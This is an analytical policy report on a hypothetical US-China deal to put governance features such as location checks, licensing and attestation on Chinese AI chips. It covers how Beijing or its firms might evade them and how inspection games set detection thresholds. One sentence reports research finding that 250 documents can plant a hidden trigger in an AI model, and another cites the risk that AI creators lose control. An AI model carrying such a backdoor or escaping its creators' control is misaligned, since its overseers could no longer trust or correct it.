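# China's incentives to evade, or only partly apply, agreed governance features on its AI chips

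## The bargain and the ways to break it

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models in data centres. Nvidia's H100 is the best known, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese line. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips and only a few companies can make them, so governments that want some control over AI have tended to start by controlling the chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since.

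Export controls put no conditions on a chip that China has designed and manufactured itself. President Trump acknowledged the problem in November 2026, saying that if America refuses to sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). One proposal is a trade in which China would build governance features into its own AI chips in return for something of value, perhaps memory, chipmaking tools or better American chips. A governance feature is a function in a chip, its server or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) that lets an outside party check or limit where or how someone uses the chip.

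In this report, "the bargain" means this hypothetical agreement. The alternative is the ban, under which the United States and its allies refuse to sell China advanced chips, memory or chipmaking tools, with no agreement and no inspection. American policy in late 2026 is looser than a full ban. Chinese buyers can get Nvidia's H200 processor under licence, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were ordering few, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

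Beijing could collect the bargain's benefits and still keep a stock of ungoverned chips, meaning AI chips that lack a working governance feature for any reason. Some of these chips would be evidence of cheating and others would be legal, depending partly on how chips are made.

### From design to data centre

Engineers at a company such as Huawei use software to lay out a circuit of tens of billions of transistors. They send the design to a fab, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Ascend chips for Huawei, though the Taiwanese company TSMC made many of the earlier ones. The fab repeatedly coats each wafer, exposes it to patterned light and etches it, for months. Machines then cut the wafer into dies, each holding one circuit. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about sixty dies as large as the H100's, and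 defects spoil some of those.

A bare die is of little use for AI because it cannot store a large model's numbers or fetch them quickly enough. A packaging plant therefore mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which separate factories make and Chinese chipmakers struggle to get. The plant then tests the finished part. Server makers put several of these parts into one machine, and data-centre operators connect the machines through fast networks so that thousands of chips can work on a single model.

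American regulators already treat these stages as separate points of control. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 keeps a presumption that certain advanced chips fall under export restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule narrows the ways that fabs and companies that assemble and test chips for others can rebut that presumption when the chip's designer lacks official approval.

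Governance features can also be added at different stages, and those added later are generally easier to remove. A circuit that stores a secret key has to be part of the chip's design, because it can't be added to a finished die. A separate security chip can go onto the circuit board much later. Firmware comes last, and whoever controls the update process can replace it in the data centre.

### What the features would do

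The best short catalogue of designs is *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It deals with American chips in foreign hands, and some of its designs serve a different purpose on Chinese chips.

In the location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a short message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds means that the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only if another device has the chip's key and answers in its place.

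CNAS wanted this check to show that an exported chip is not in China. Under the bargain, most of the chips would be in China legitimately, so the check would need to show that each one is in the building China declared. That is a much tighter test, because placing a chip within 15 kilometres requires a reply within a tenth of a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to compute it. Each declared data centre would need a server very close by, on Chinese soil, that the inspecting side trusted.

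Licensing limits the chip as well as checking it. In the version CNAS describes, the chip needs a valid licence, which it uses up as it performs operations. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops. If the issuer were foreign, Beijing would be giving an outsider a say over whether Chinese data centres run at all. Given China's distrust of foreign-controlled chips, licensing is presumably the hardest feature to get into an agreement. A milder limit allows fast communication only among a certain number of chips, so a buyer can run many small jobs but cannot join the chips into one cluster big enough to train a frontier model.

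Attestation is a statement from the chip about its identity, location, software or workload, signed with a key inside the chip so that another party can check it. In the simplest case, the statement shows that the chip is running approved firmware. CNAS also describes a more ambitious use, in which the hardware reports how much computing a training run used, or what type of data went into it, without exposing the code or data. This would be the most informative feature for an agreement about AI, since an inspector can learn little about what a chip is doing from its location.

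Much of the necessary technology is already in commercial use. Apple's iPhones use similar means to block unauthorised software, and Google uses such hardware to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But CNAS warns that such commercial designs generally do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and it calls for significant hardening. Its proposals also assume that the chip's manufacturer can be trusted, even if its users cannot. Under the bargain, Chinese companies would design the chip, write the firmware and own the building, so an American inspector would have to check whether the feature was built to work as agreed, as well as whether somebody had tampered with it.

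Rewarding governance features with market access has an American precedent. In October 2023 the Commerce Department invited proposals for exempting chips from export controls if their hardware could limit the training of dangerous models. That offer was for companies selling American technology, and an equivalent offer to Beijing would have to come out of talks that have barely started.

### Where the talks stand

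China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it. Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington, during which the governments agreed on a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek technology outlet InfoCom.

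Trump did not sound ready to trade technology for inspections. He told reporters that America led China by at least a year, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as adding, "I'm not looking to open it up."

On 10 November, Bessent described a modest agenda in which he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Within a week, Washington announced the new chip rule, which restricts Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in data centres abroad. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so the Treasury, Bessent's department, was running the AI dialogue and drafting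 chip restrictions at the same time.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that stays under human control, but does not mention chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough and reported that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest American curbs.

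Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reported no details about them or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump also said that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue.

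None of these announcements covers features on Chinese chips, declarations of output or inspections of fabs. The dialogue would suit a bargain in one respect, because it is part of the trade talks and the officials who would discuss chip features are already negotiating tariffs and market access. Letting foreigners count wafers would still go far beyond exchanging testing methods.

### Three ways to break it

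**Undeclared production** means making AI chips at a fab, on a production line or in a quantity that China has not reported. A fab might report 10,000 wafers and process 12,000, or the declaration might omit a whole production line. An undeclared chip could still carry a working governance feature, but the other side wouldn't check it because they wouldn't know the chip existed.

**Selective deployment** means fitting or activating the agreed features on only some chips, such as those that inspectors see or foreigners buy. China could break the bargain this way even while reporting its output accurately. For example, it could report 100,000 chips, all built with the required circuit, but switch the circuit on only in the 60,000 that go to data centres on the inspectors' list.

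**Disabling after inspection** means tampering with a chip that left the factory with its feature working and passed its check. Someone later loads different firmware, cuts the circuit or copies the key into another device that responds in the chip's place. Unlike in selective deployment, the feature works on the day of the check. A random sample at the factory gate could catch a chip that never had a working feature, but only a repeat visit or a continuing stream of attestations might reveal one that was altered six months later. Even a gap in that stream is ambiguous, because chips also stop sending attestations when they fail, lose their network connection or go into storage.

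A determined government could combine these methods, for instance by making chips without the feature on a secret production line and installing them in a secret data centre. This is best classed as undeclared production, because the false chip count keeps inspectors from ever asking whether those chips have the feature.

### Three things that only look like cheating

A realistic agreement would probably include some military exemption, because it is hard to imagine either government letting a rival attest to the workloads of its armed forces. Ungoverned chips covered by the exemption would be legal, so an inspector who finds an ungoverned chip has not necessarily found a violation.

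But nobody could then check what the exempt chips were doing, and they could run civilian training jobs as easily as military ones, so a limit on their use would be close to unenforceable. It would be easier to enforce a limit on their number, because inspectors could count the chips at the packaging plant before the army took delivery. Exceeding the agreed number would be a breach, however the army used the extra chips.

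**Chips from before the bargain** would lack any feature that needs its own circuit, because such a circuit can't be added to a finished die. China already has a large stock of AI chips, so the agreement would need a cut-off date and a declaration of existing stock. Beijing could gain by misstating that stock in either direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the true stock were 400,000 H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one H100. Declaring 300,000 would hide 100,000 old units. Declaring 500,000 would let China make 100,000 new ungoverned units and pass them off as old ones. The overstatement would be less obvious as a deception because it would look like candour. Requiring serial numbers in the original declaration would make it harder, since China would have to list chips it had not yet made.

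The most awkward case is **a firm that cheats without Beijing's knowledge**. A chipmaker might leave the feature off because customers dislike it, or a cloud company might disable it to avoid downtime. The physical evidence would be the same as if the state had ordered the selective deployment or disabling, and foreign inspectors could rarely prove what officials knew.

A more practical test is how Beijing responds when told of a violation. If it recalls the chips and punishes the company, it has kept its side of the bargain. If it stalls, it becomes responsible for the violation. This test does not catch a government that deliberately avoids finding out. The American remote-access rule deals with a similar evasion among private companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter cannot just plead ignorance of who uses a foreign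 data centre. The exporter has to obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, and if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before proceeding. The bargain could put a comparable duty on Beijing to inspect its own firms. Failing to inspect them would then be a violation in itself, and nobody would need to prove what Beijing knew.

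### A Huawei chip, governed abroad and ungoverned at home

Suppose Huawei sells Ascend servers with working location checks and attestation to a Malaysian company, and sells the same model with neither to a Chinese company in Shanghai. This may be entirely legal, depending on the terms the two governments wrote down, even though it looks like a clear case of selective deployment.

| What the text covers | The ungoverned chip in Shanghai |
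|---|---|
| Every AI chip that China makes above a set performance | Breach |
| AI chips that leave China | No breach |
| AI chips in any data centre above a set size | Breach in a large cluster, no breach in a small one |
| AI chips that serve Chinese companies, in any country | Breach, while the Malaysian company's chip would need no feature |
| Only chips for which China claims a benefit | Breach only if China claimed a benefit for this one |

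Beijing would have good reason to prefer the version that covers only exports, because it would reassure foreign customers and leave domestic computing unaffected. That version would be much less useful to Washington, which worries most about the chips inside China. Anyone who calls Huawei's conduct cheating without citing the agreed text is assuming that the broadest version was adopted.

Washington's own rules show how much wording can matter. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies according to where the customer is headquartered, not where the chip is. It covers a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a Commerce Department measure. One H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. National Law Review notes that the rule can also cover chips already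 in place if their owner later begins to provide such access. Under a bargain modelled on this rule, a chip could move in or out of coverage with no change to the hardware.

Loose wording left the scope of an earlier American rule unclear. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule did not say whether this covered Chinese companies that only rented computing time on the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), renting appeared to be allowed through the mid-2020s, and data centres sprang up in South-East Asia to serve Chinese customers. In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position that the 2023 wording had prohibited the practice all along.

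BIS can try to impose its reading of its regulations on the companies it regulates. Neither party to the bargain could do that to the other, so under a vague clause each could in good faith call the same conduct a violation or compliance. The export-only version has this problem. A foreign company could rent time on ungoverned Ascend chips in Shanghai and use the computing power abroad, and the parties could disagree about whether that counts as an export when the chips never leave China.

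## China's reasons to cheat and to comply

Even if an agreement specified precisely which chips need a working feature, Beijing would still have to decide whether to honour it. Outsiders have only indirect evidence of what Beijing would do, mainly Chinese officials' statements about American chips and China's actions after earlier promises.

### Secrets and spare chips

China's most obvious reason to cheat is to keep military and intelligence work secret. If its chips attest to their workloads, a foreign government could learn how much computing power goes to codebreaking or weapons design. Location checks reveal less, but they can still point to military use if the chips are at a missile institute.

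An exemption for military chips would solve only part of this problem. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* notes that military institutions take part in Chinese AI research, so some sensitive work presumably runs in universities and commercial data centres, which an exemption for army bases would not cover. The size of the exemption would also indicate how many chips the army needs. If the army needed 200,000 chips and Beijing wanted Washington to think it needed 50,000, Beijing would have to hide the other 150,000.

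The commentator Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Chinese state is good at directing companies and allocating land and power, but poorly suited to disclosing military-linked work truthfully. This seems right, though the Pentagon would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either. A government that wanted only to keep such work secret would hide the chips used for it and could comply with the rest of the agreement.

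Beijing might also keep ungoverned chips in case the United States withdraws from the agreement, and American policy has given it reason to. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the export limits, then allowed them again in July (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). In November 2026 Washington announced its new limits on remote access three days before Trump met Xi. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that Washington does not want China to have a stable source of advanced computing power. Chinese officials will also remember that the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal.

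Even people who want an agreement expect it to be fragile. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario built around a US-China deal to slow AI development. Friedman reports that the group's own analysis found a roughly 48 percent chance that such a deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A government that believed this estimate would have strong reason to hedge against the deal's failure.

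China could also hedge without cheating, by keeping its older chips, stockpiling memory and developing its own chipmaking tools, all of which the agreement might allow. It is already trying to become self-sufficient and immune to what it sees as technological "containment", according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The more control a feature gives to outsiders, the more Beijing would want some chips without it. A chip that only reports its location would keep computing if the Americans left the agreement, but one that needs an American licence would not.

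### The H20 and the fear of an off-switch

Beijing voiced suspicion of such features on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. The CAC claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also mentioned American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions (TRT World, 2025). The regulator told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks and submit supporting material. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

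The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in May 2025. It would require high-end chips to have "security mechanisms" for detecting smuggling, though Tang reports that it had not advanced since. The CAC had less evidence for its shutdown claim. It relied on what the unnamed experts said was technically possible and did not report finding a shutdown function in an H20.

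Beijing may have had less sincere reasons for the summons. It came about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume and, as Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia*, only days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm. Beijing may have wanted leverage in those talks, or a reason for Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. It could have wanted both and still been worried about the chips. In testimony to the US-China commission, Lohn (2026) describes China's incentives as mixed, since it bans American models and restricts purchases of American chips while actively trying to acquire the technology. He expects that the Chinese have also noticed American research showing that 250 documents are enough to plant a hidden trigger in an AI model.

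A governance feature would alarm China less on a Huawei chip than on an Nvidia chip, because Chinese engineers would have designed the circuit and would know whether it contained a secret switch. China would still worry about the functions that the agreement openly required. A foreign licence issuer could disable chips by withholding their licences, and a reliable register of chip locations, though harmless in peacetime, could be used as a target list in a war. If these fears are sincere, China would be most tempted to install working features in ordinary commercial data centres but not in the ones it would need in a crisis.

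### Catching up

The simplest version of the bargain gives China goods in return for putting governance features on its AI chips, and does not limit American AI. Under that version, chips without these features would help China only as much as any other chips. They would help more if the agreement also restrained American companies, because China could secretly train models while those companies held back.

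China's gain from cheating may be smaller than it looks. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. A secret Chinese project would have fewer new American ideas to copy, unless the agreement required the Americans to publish them.

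It is also unclear how much Beijing cares about being first to the most advanced AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI that makes many industries more productive and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that Xi has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, but a country can lead in factory robots or medical software without racing to AGI.

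If Chan is right, Beijing has less reason to hide a giant training cluster, but also less reason to sign an agreement whose main attraction is a tie in the AGI race. A dramatic American breakthrough, however, might make a secret cluster attractive to Chinese leaders who had never wanted one.

### What China would get by complying

China's most tangible reason to comply is that it needs things the other side can supply. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, finds that China cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication its ambitions require. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Treasury secretary says China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Both have an interest in showing that American controls work, but China's trouble getting high-bandwidth memory supports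 their assessment.

Although China is short of chips, it is not eager for every kind of help. Bessent attributed the scarcity of Chinese orders for the H200 to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. Beijing might therefore comply to get memory or chipmaking tools, which would help that industry, but care much less about getting finished American chips, which compete with it. Its need for all of these will shrink as Chinese suppliers improve.

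China would also benefit if the risks from AI fell. A centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that no major power wants to fall behind, but that AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological research and autonomous weapons can cause instability that spreads across borders. Kokotajlo adds that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is dangerous to the country that owns it, because its creators may lose control of it. The Communist Party guards its own control closely, so it has an obvious reason to care about this risk.

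This motive gives China more reason to want an agreement than to obey every clause. If the agreement made the world safer, China would get most of that benefit even if it hid a few thousand chips. But Beijing might find some features useful for its own purposes. It could use attestations from data centres to monitor its technology companies, provided its officials could read them too.

Limits on American companies would make a secret Chinese project more valuable, but they would also give China a lot to lose, since Washington would presumably drop the limits if it caught China cheating. China could also lose its supplies of memory chips and chipmaking tools, and foreign buyers of Huawei's servers might stop trusting the attestations those servers send. Whether these risks would deter cheating depends on how likely Beijing thinks it is to get caught.

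### Cheating that Beijing did not order

So far, "Beijing" has meant a single decision-maker. The leadership would sign the agreement, but companies, provincial officials and army officers would carry it out, and some of them would be worse off under it.

Huawei would have to pay for engineering the features and handle customers' complaints about them. It could comply on paper by building a working circuit, then give favoured customers firmware that ignores it. The army could also press Huawei for servers without the feature. Refusing would be difficult, because China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist state intelligence work and keep it secret. Huawei's managers might not know whether China's leadership had approved the request, and they could not safely ask a foreign inspector about it.

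A foundry such as SMIC has a different opportunity to cheat, because it knows better than anyone else what share of its dies work. If managers reported 30 working dies per wafer and got 36, they could sell six undeclared dies from each wafer. They might do this for profit, or to meet a production target they couldn't reach within the declared limits.

Provincial and city governments invest in chip factories and data centres, and officials' careers have long depended partly on local growth. Local officials could warn a factory before an inspection or fail to report a new production line. Officials have done something similar with air pollution data. In 2017 a court convicted environmental officials in Xi'an over a scheme to stuff cotton into the intakes of air-quality monitors, which made the air look cleaner in the readings sent to the central government. The central government had wanted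 accurate readings, and it eventually sent its own inspectors into the provinces to get round local officials.

The army is the hardest case because civilian officials may not know what it is doing. In January 2007 it destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a missile, and the foreign ministry took twelve days to confirm the test. Foreign observers still disagree about whether the diplomats were stalling or uninformed. Diplomats might likewise sign a chip declaration without knowing that its numbers are wrong.

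Beijing's ignorance would be more believable for some violations than for others. Small factories in eastern China kept making CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical, after the national ban, and the leadership could plausibly have missed them. Very few Chinese fabs can make advanced AI chips, and they depend heavily on state support, so the leadership could hardly overlook large undeclared production for long. It could more plausibly miss violations once the chips are in use, because so many companies run data centres.

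### Would China sign in order to cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that American companies would obey an AI treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in AI models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

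The asymmetry they describe is a serious problem, since a Chinese company secretly ordered to break the agreement could not appeal to an independent court. Their evidence about Chinese intentions is weaker. They cite one concrete example to support their claim that China habitually takes the benefits of agreements and dodges the duties, an article on the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment. Their examples from arms control are the Soviet Union and Germany after the Treaty of Versailles.

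The AI Futures Project also assumes that China is behind, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In its scenario, the United States has a large and compounding lead in AI and computing power by 2029, and falling behind grows more frightening as AI becomes more powerful. Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the scenario, explains in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that an "enforced tie" would therefore suit China. Research would become public, the leaders would hold back, and Chinese companies could catch up without breaking any rules.

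The two sides disagree less about China's character than they seem to. Alexander says the plan is meant to work even if each country tries as hard as it can to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification almost impossible, in a section they disclose was largely written by an AI model. The AI Futures Project believes that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare and check.

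Both could also be right about what Beijing wants. A country that is behind might prefer a tie that both sides honour to an open race, but prefer a secret lead to either. It would sign an agreement, then cheat if it expected to get away with it. China's behaviour in negotiations would offer some evidence of its intentions. A government that planned to cheat would resist surprise visits to its fabs, though so would one with legitimate military secrets. A government that mainly wanted the tie would want strong inspections in both countries, because it would need proof that the Americans were complying.

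The hopeful argument assumes that China expects to lose without a deal, which may not be true. An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that a rising power that leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots would accept such invasive terms to avoid a defeat it may not foresee. A reply defending the plan conceded that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer a less capable AI industry that they control.

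The argument also assumes a much larger deal than one that trades chip features for memory or tools. There is no tie to enforce unless the United States limits its own companies. Friedman observes that Washington is most likely to refuse the very concessions that would attract Beijing.

### What China did after three earlier promises

Of the three cases, missile exports are the closest to a bargain over technology. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese sales of M-11 missile technology to Pakistan, blocking exports of satellites and fast computers to China. China then promised to observe the main international guidelines on missile exports, and Washington lifted the sanctions in 1992. By August 1993 American officials had concluded that more M-11 technology had reached Pakistan, and they imposed sanctions again. China made a firmer promise in 1994 and got relief again. In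 2000 it promised not to help any country build missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons, and Washington waived penalties for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran. Less than a year later, Washington imposed sanctions on another Chinese company over missile parts for Pakistan.

American intelligence agencies found the transfers with satellites and other secret sources, but officials argued for years over whether evidence of missiles in crates was strong enough to trigger the heaviest sanctions. Those sanctions would have damaged trade that the White House wanted to protect.

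This record is the pessimists' best evidence, because China repeatedly collected a benefit while the transfers continued. But the promises had some effect, since American complaints after 2000 were mostly about parts and know-how and less about complete missiles. The early promises were also open to dispute. The guidelines covered missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and China could say that the M-11, with its heavier standard warhead, fell just short of that range. The 1994 text closed this gap by covering any missile "inherently capable" of that performance.

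The case also cannot show who in China decided on each sale. The best-known later supplier was Li Fangwei, a businessman whom American prosecutors accused of selling missile materials to Iran. The United States complained about him for years, but the Chinese government did not stop him, which is damning even if he began on his own initiative.

In the **cyber-espionage accord** of September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its companies. The deal did not cover spying for military or political purposes. China agreed after American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking, and while Washington was preparing sanctions.

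In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it believed were based in China had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, and FireEye thought Xi's reorganisation of the army and the public exposure of Chinese hackers had contributed to it. In late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the accord's limits. American prosecutors soon charged two men with stealing business secrets from companies around the world in a campaign linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

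This picture is based on the break-ins that security companies and intelligence agencies detected, so some of the apparent improvement may have been better concealment. The hacking may also have moved from the army to the more careful ministry. Even with perfect data, it would be hard to tell whether Beijing had planned from the start to break the accord or lost interest as relations worsened. But the timing suggests that threats and exposure influenced China at least as much as signing the accord did.

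In the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who tracked the purchases monthly, calculated that China bought 57 percent of the promised total and none of the extra $200 billion.

He found this in trade statistics that both governments publish. China hid nothing, so the case is a poor guide to whether it would hide chips. The case is also weak evidence of bad faith, because the pandemic began within weeks of the signing, Boeing's best-selling airliner was grounded, and many economists had considered the targets unrealistic.

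The case is more informative about what happens after a visible failure. The United States had halved tariffs on about $120 billion of Chinese goods soon after the signing. The deal allowed it to retaliate if China fell short, but the Biden administration, which took office halfway through the two years, did not retaliate over the missed purchases, and China kept the lower tariffs.

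## When cheating pays

China publicly missed its Phase One purchase targets and suffered almost no consequences. Getting caught deters a government only if a penalty follows. Whether hiding chips would be worthwhile for Beijing therefore depends on how much it would gain by succeeding, how much it would lose by getting caught, and how likely it would be to get caught.

### The detection threshold

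*V* is what China gains from successful cheating beyond what it would get by complying, such as computing power for secret military work or insurance against an American withdrawal. If the other side catches China in time, China forfeits *V* and also loses *L*, which includes any benefits of the bargain that it would otherwise have kept. The probability of timely detection is *p*.

If complying counts as zero, the expected value of cheating is

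(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*

because China gains *V* when it escapes detection and loses *L* when it doesn't. Cheating is unprofitable when this total is negative, which happens when

*p* > *V*/(*V* + *L*)

The fraction on the right is the detection threshold. If *V* and *L* are both 10, the threshold is 10/20, or 50 percent, because an even chance of winning 10 or losing 10 averages out to zero.

| Gain from cheating (*V*) | Further loss if caught (*L*) | Detection threshold |
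|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 40 | 10 | 80% |

The units are illustrative, and nobody has measured *V* or *L* for Chinese chips. Only the ratio between them matters, so a gain of 1 and a loss of 4 would also give 20 percent. If the penalty is heavy enough, cheating is still not worthwhile when inspectors miss almost four violations in five, but a large enough gain means they have to catch more than four in five.

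Detection has to be timely because China keeps the gain if inspectors find a secret cluster after it has finished training the model. The formula counts a late discovery as no discovery, which slightly overstates the appeal of cheating if Washington would punish a late discovery anyway. Longer violations are also more likely to be detected. A 10 percent chance of detection each year adds up to about 41 percent over five years, so building a fab that must stay hidden for five years to be worthwhile is much riskier than disabling the governance features in a data centre for three months.

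All three quantities are Beijing's own estimates. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989), written at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, analyzes short-notice inspections in the Soviet Union on the same basis. A surveillance method that Washington keeps secret might catch a Chinese violation, but it can't deter one, because Beijing doesn't know to include it in *p*.

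Someone other than the government in Beijing may also be making the estimate. If Huawei cheats on its own initiative, it keeps the gain while the country loses the memory chips. Unless Beijing would punish Huawei, the company's own *L* is close to zero and its threshold close to 100 percent.

### False alarms

So far, a China that complies has nothing to fear. Lippitz and Strait also allow for inspectors who accuse an innocent country. Suppose that this happens with probability *f* when China complies, and that a false accusation costs China the same *L* as a true one. Complying is then worth −*fL*, and the threshold rises to

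(*V* + *fL*)/(*V* + *L*)

With a gain of 10, a loss of 40 and a 10 percent chance of false accusation, the threshold is 28 percent instead of 20. If the chance of false accusation is 25 percent, the threshold rises to 40 percent. Heavier penalties cannot solve this problem because they also make honesty riskier, so *p* still has to exceed *f* however large *L* becomes.

False alarms would be a problem with attestations, since a chip that stops sending them may only be broken. A government that reacts every time this happens will catch more cheating but make more false accusations, and waiting for proof has the opposite effect. Lippitz and Strait point out that only a better verification system can reduce missed cheating and false accusations at once.

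### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce cheating

The threshold is calculated for a fixed *p*, but the inspecting side decides how often to look. Mathematicians have studied this decision since the 1960s using models called inspection games.

In a simple version, American inspectors choose whether to visit a Chinese site while China chooses whether to cheat there, and neither knows the other's choice. A visit always catches cheating in time. The inspectors lose 1 point for each visit and 20 for each violation they miss. If China always complied, the inspectors would stop visiting. China would then start cheating, and the visits would resume. The only stable outcome is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its strategy.

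China reaches that balance when the chance of a visit equals the detection threshold, which is 50 percent if *V* and *L* are both 10. The inspectors reach it when the chance of cheating is 5 percent, because 5 percent of 20 equals the cost of a visit.

If the penalty *L* rises from 10 to 40, the visit rate falls from 50 percent to 20, but the rate of cheating stays at 5 percent because *L* doesn't affect the inspectors' calculation. At first, China cheats less because the penalty is heavier. The inspectors then have less reason to visit, so they save money by cutting visits until cheating is as attractive as it was before.

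This result depends on the inspectors gaining nothing from the penalty. If Washington valued catching China for its own sake, a heavier penalty might make the inspectors look harder, and cheating would fall. Real governments also don't choose their policies at random according to set probabilities. But the underlying problem is familiar, because after several years of clean reports somebody in Congress would surely ask why America was still paying for inspectors.

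### Announcing the inspection rate

The inspectors can escape this trap by committing in advance to a visit rate. The mathematician Michael Maschler analysed this approach, now called inspector leadership, in 1966. Suppose the threshold is 20 percent and the agreement commits the inspectors to a 21 percent chance of visiting each site. China then does better by complying, so the rate of cheating drops from 5 percent to zero. Because the visits find nothing, the inspectors would be tempted to skip them and restart the cycle, but the agreement prevents this. A heavier penalty becomes useful again, because it allows a lower visit rate with no extra cheating.

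In the leadership approach, the inspector tells the other side what its procedures will be, and under reasonable assumptions the other side complies. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) considers this approach a natural fit for this kind of problem. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends it to inspections that can produce false alarms.

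The announcement has to state how often visits will happen but keep the dates secret, and it has to be believable. A promise of frequent visits would have little credibility if Congress could cancel the budget the following year, so the bargain would need several years of guaranteed funding, and perhaps a random draw that both governments could check.

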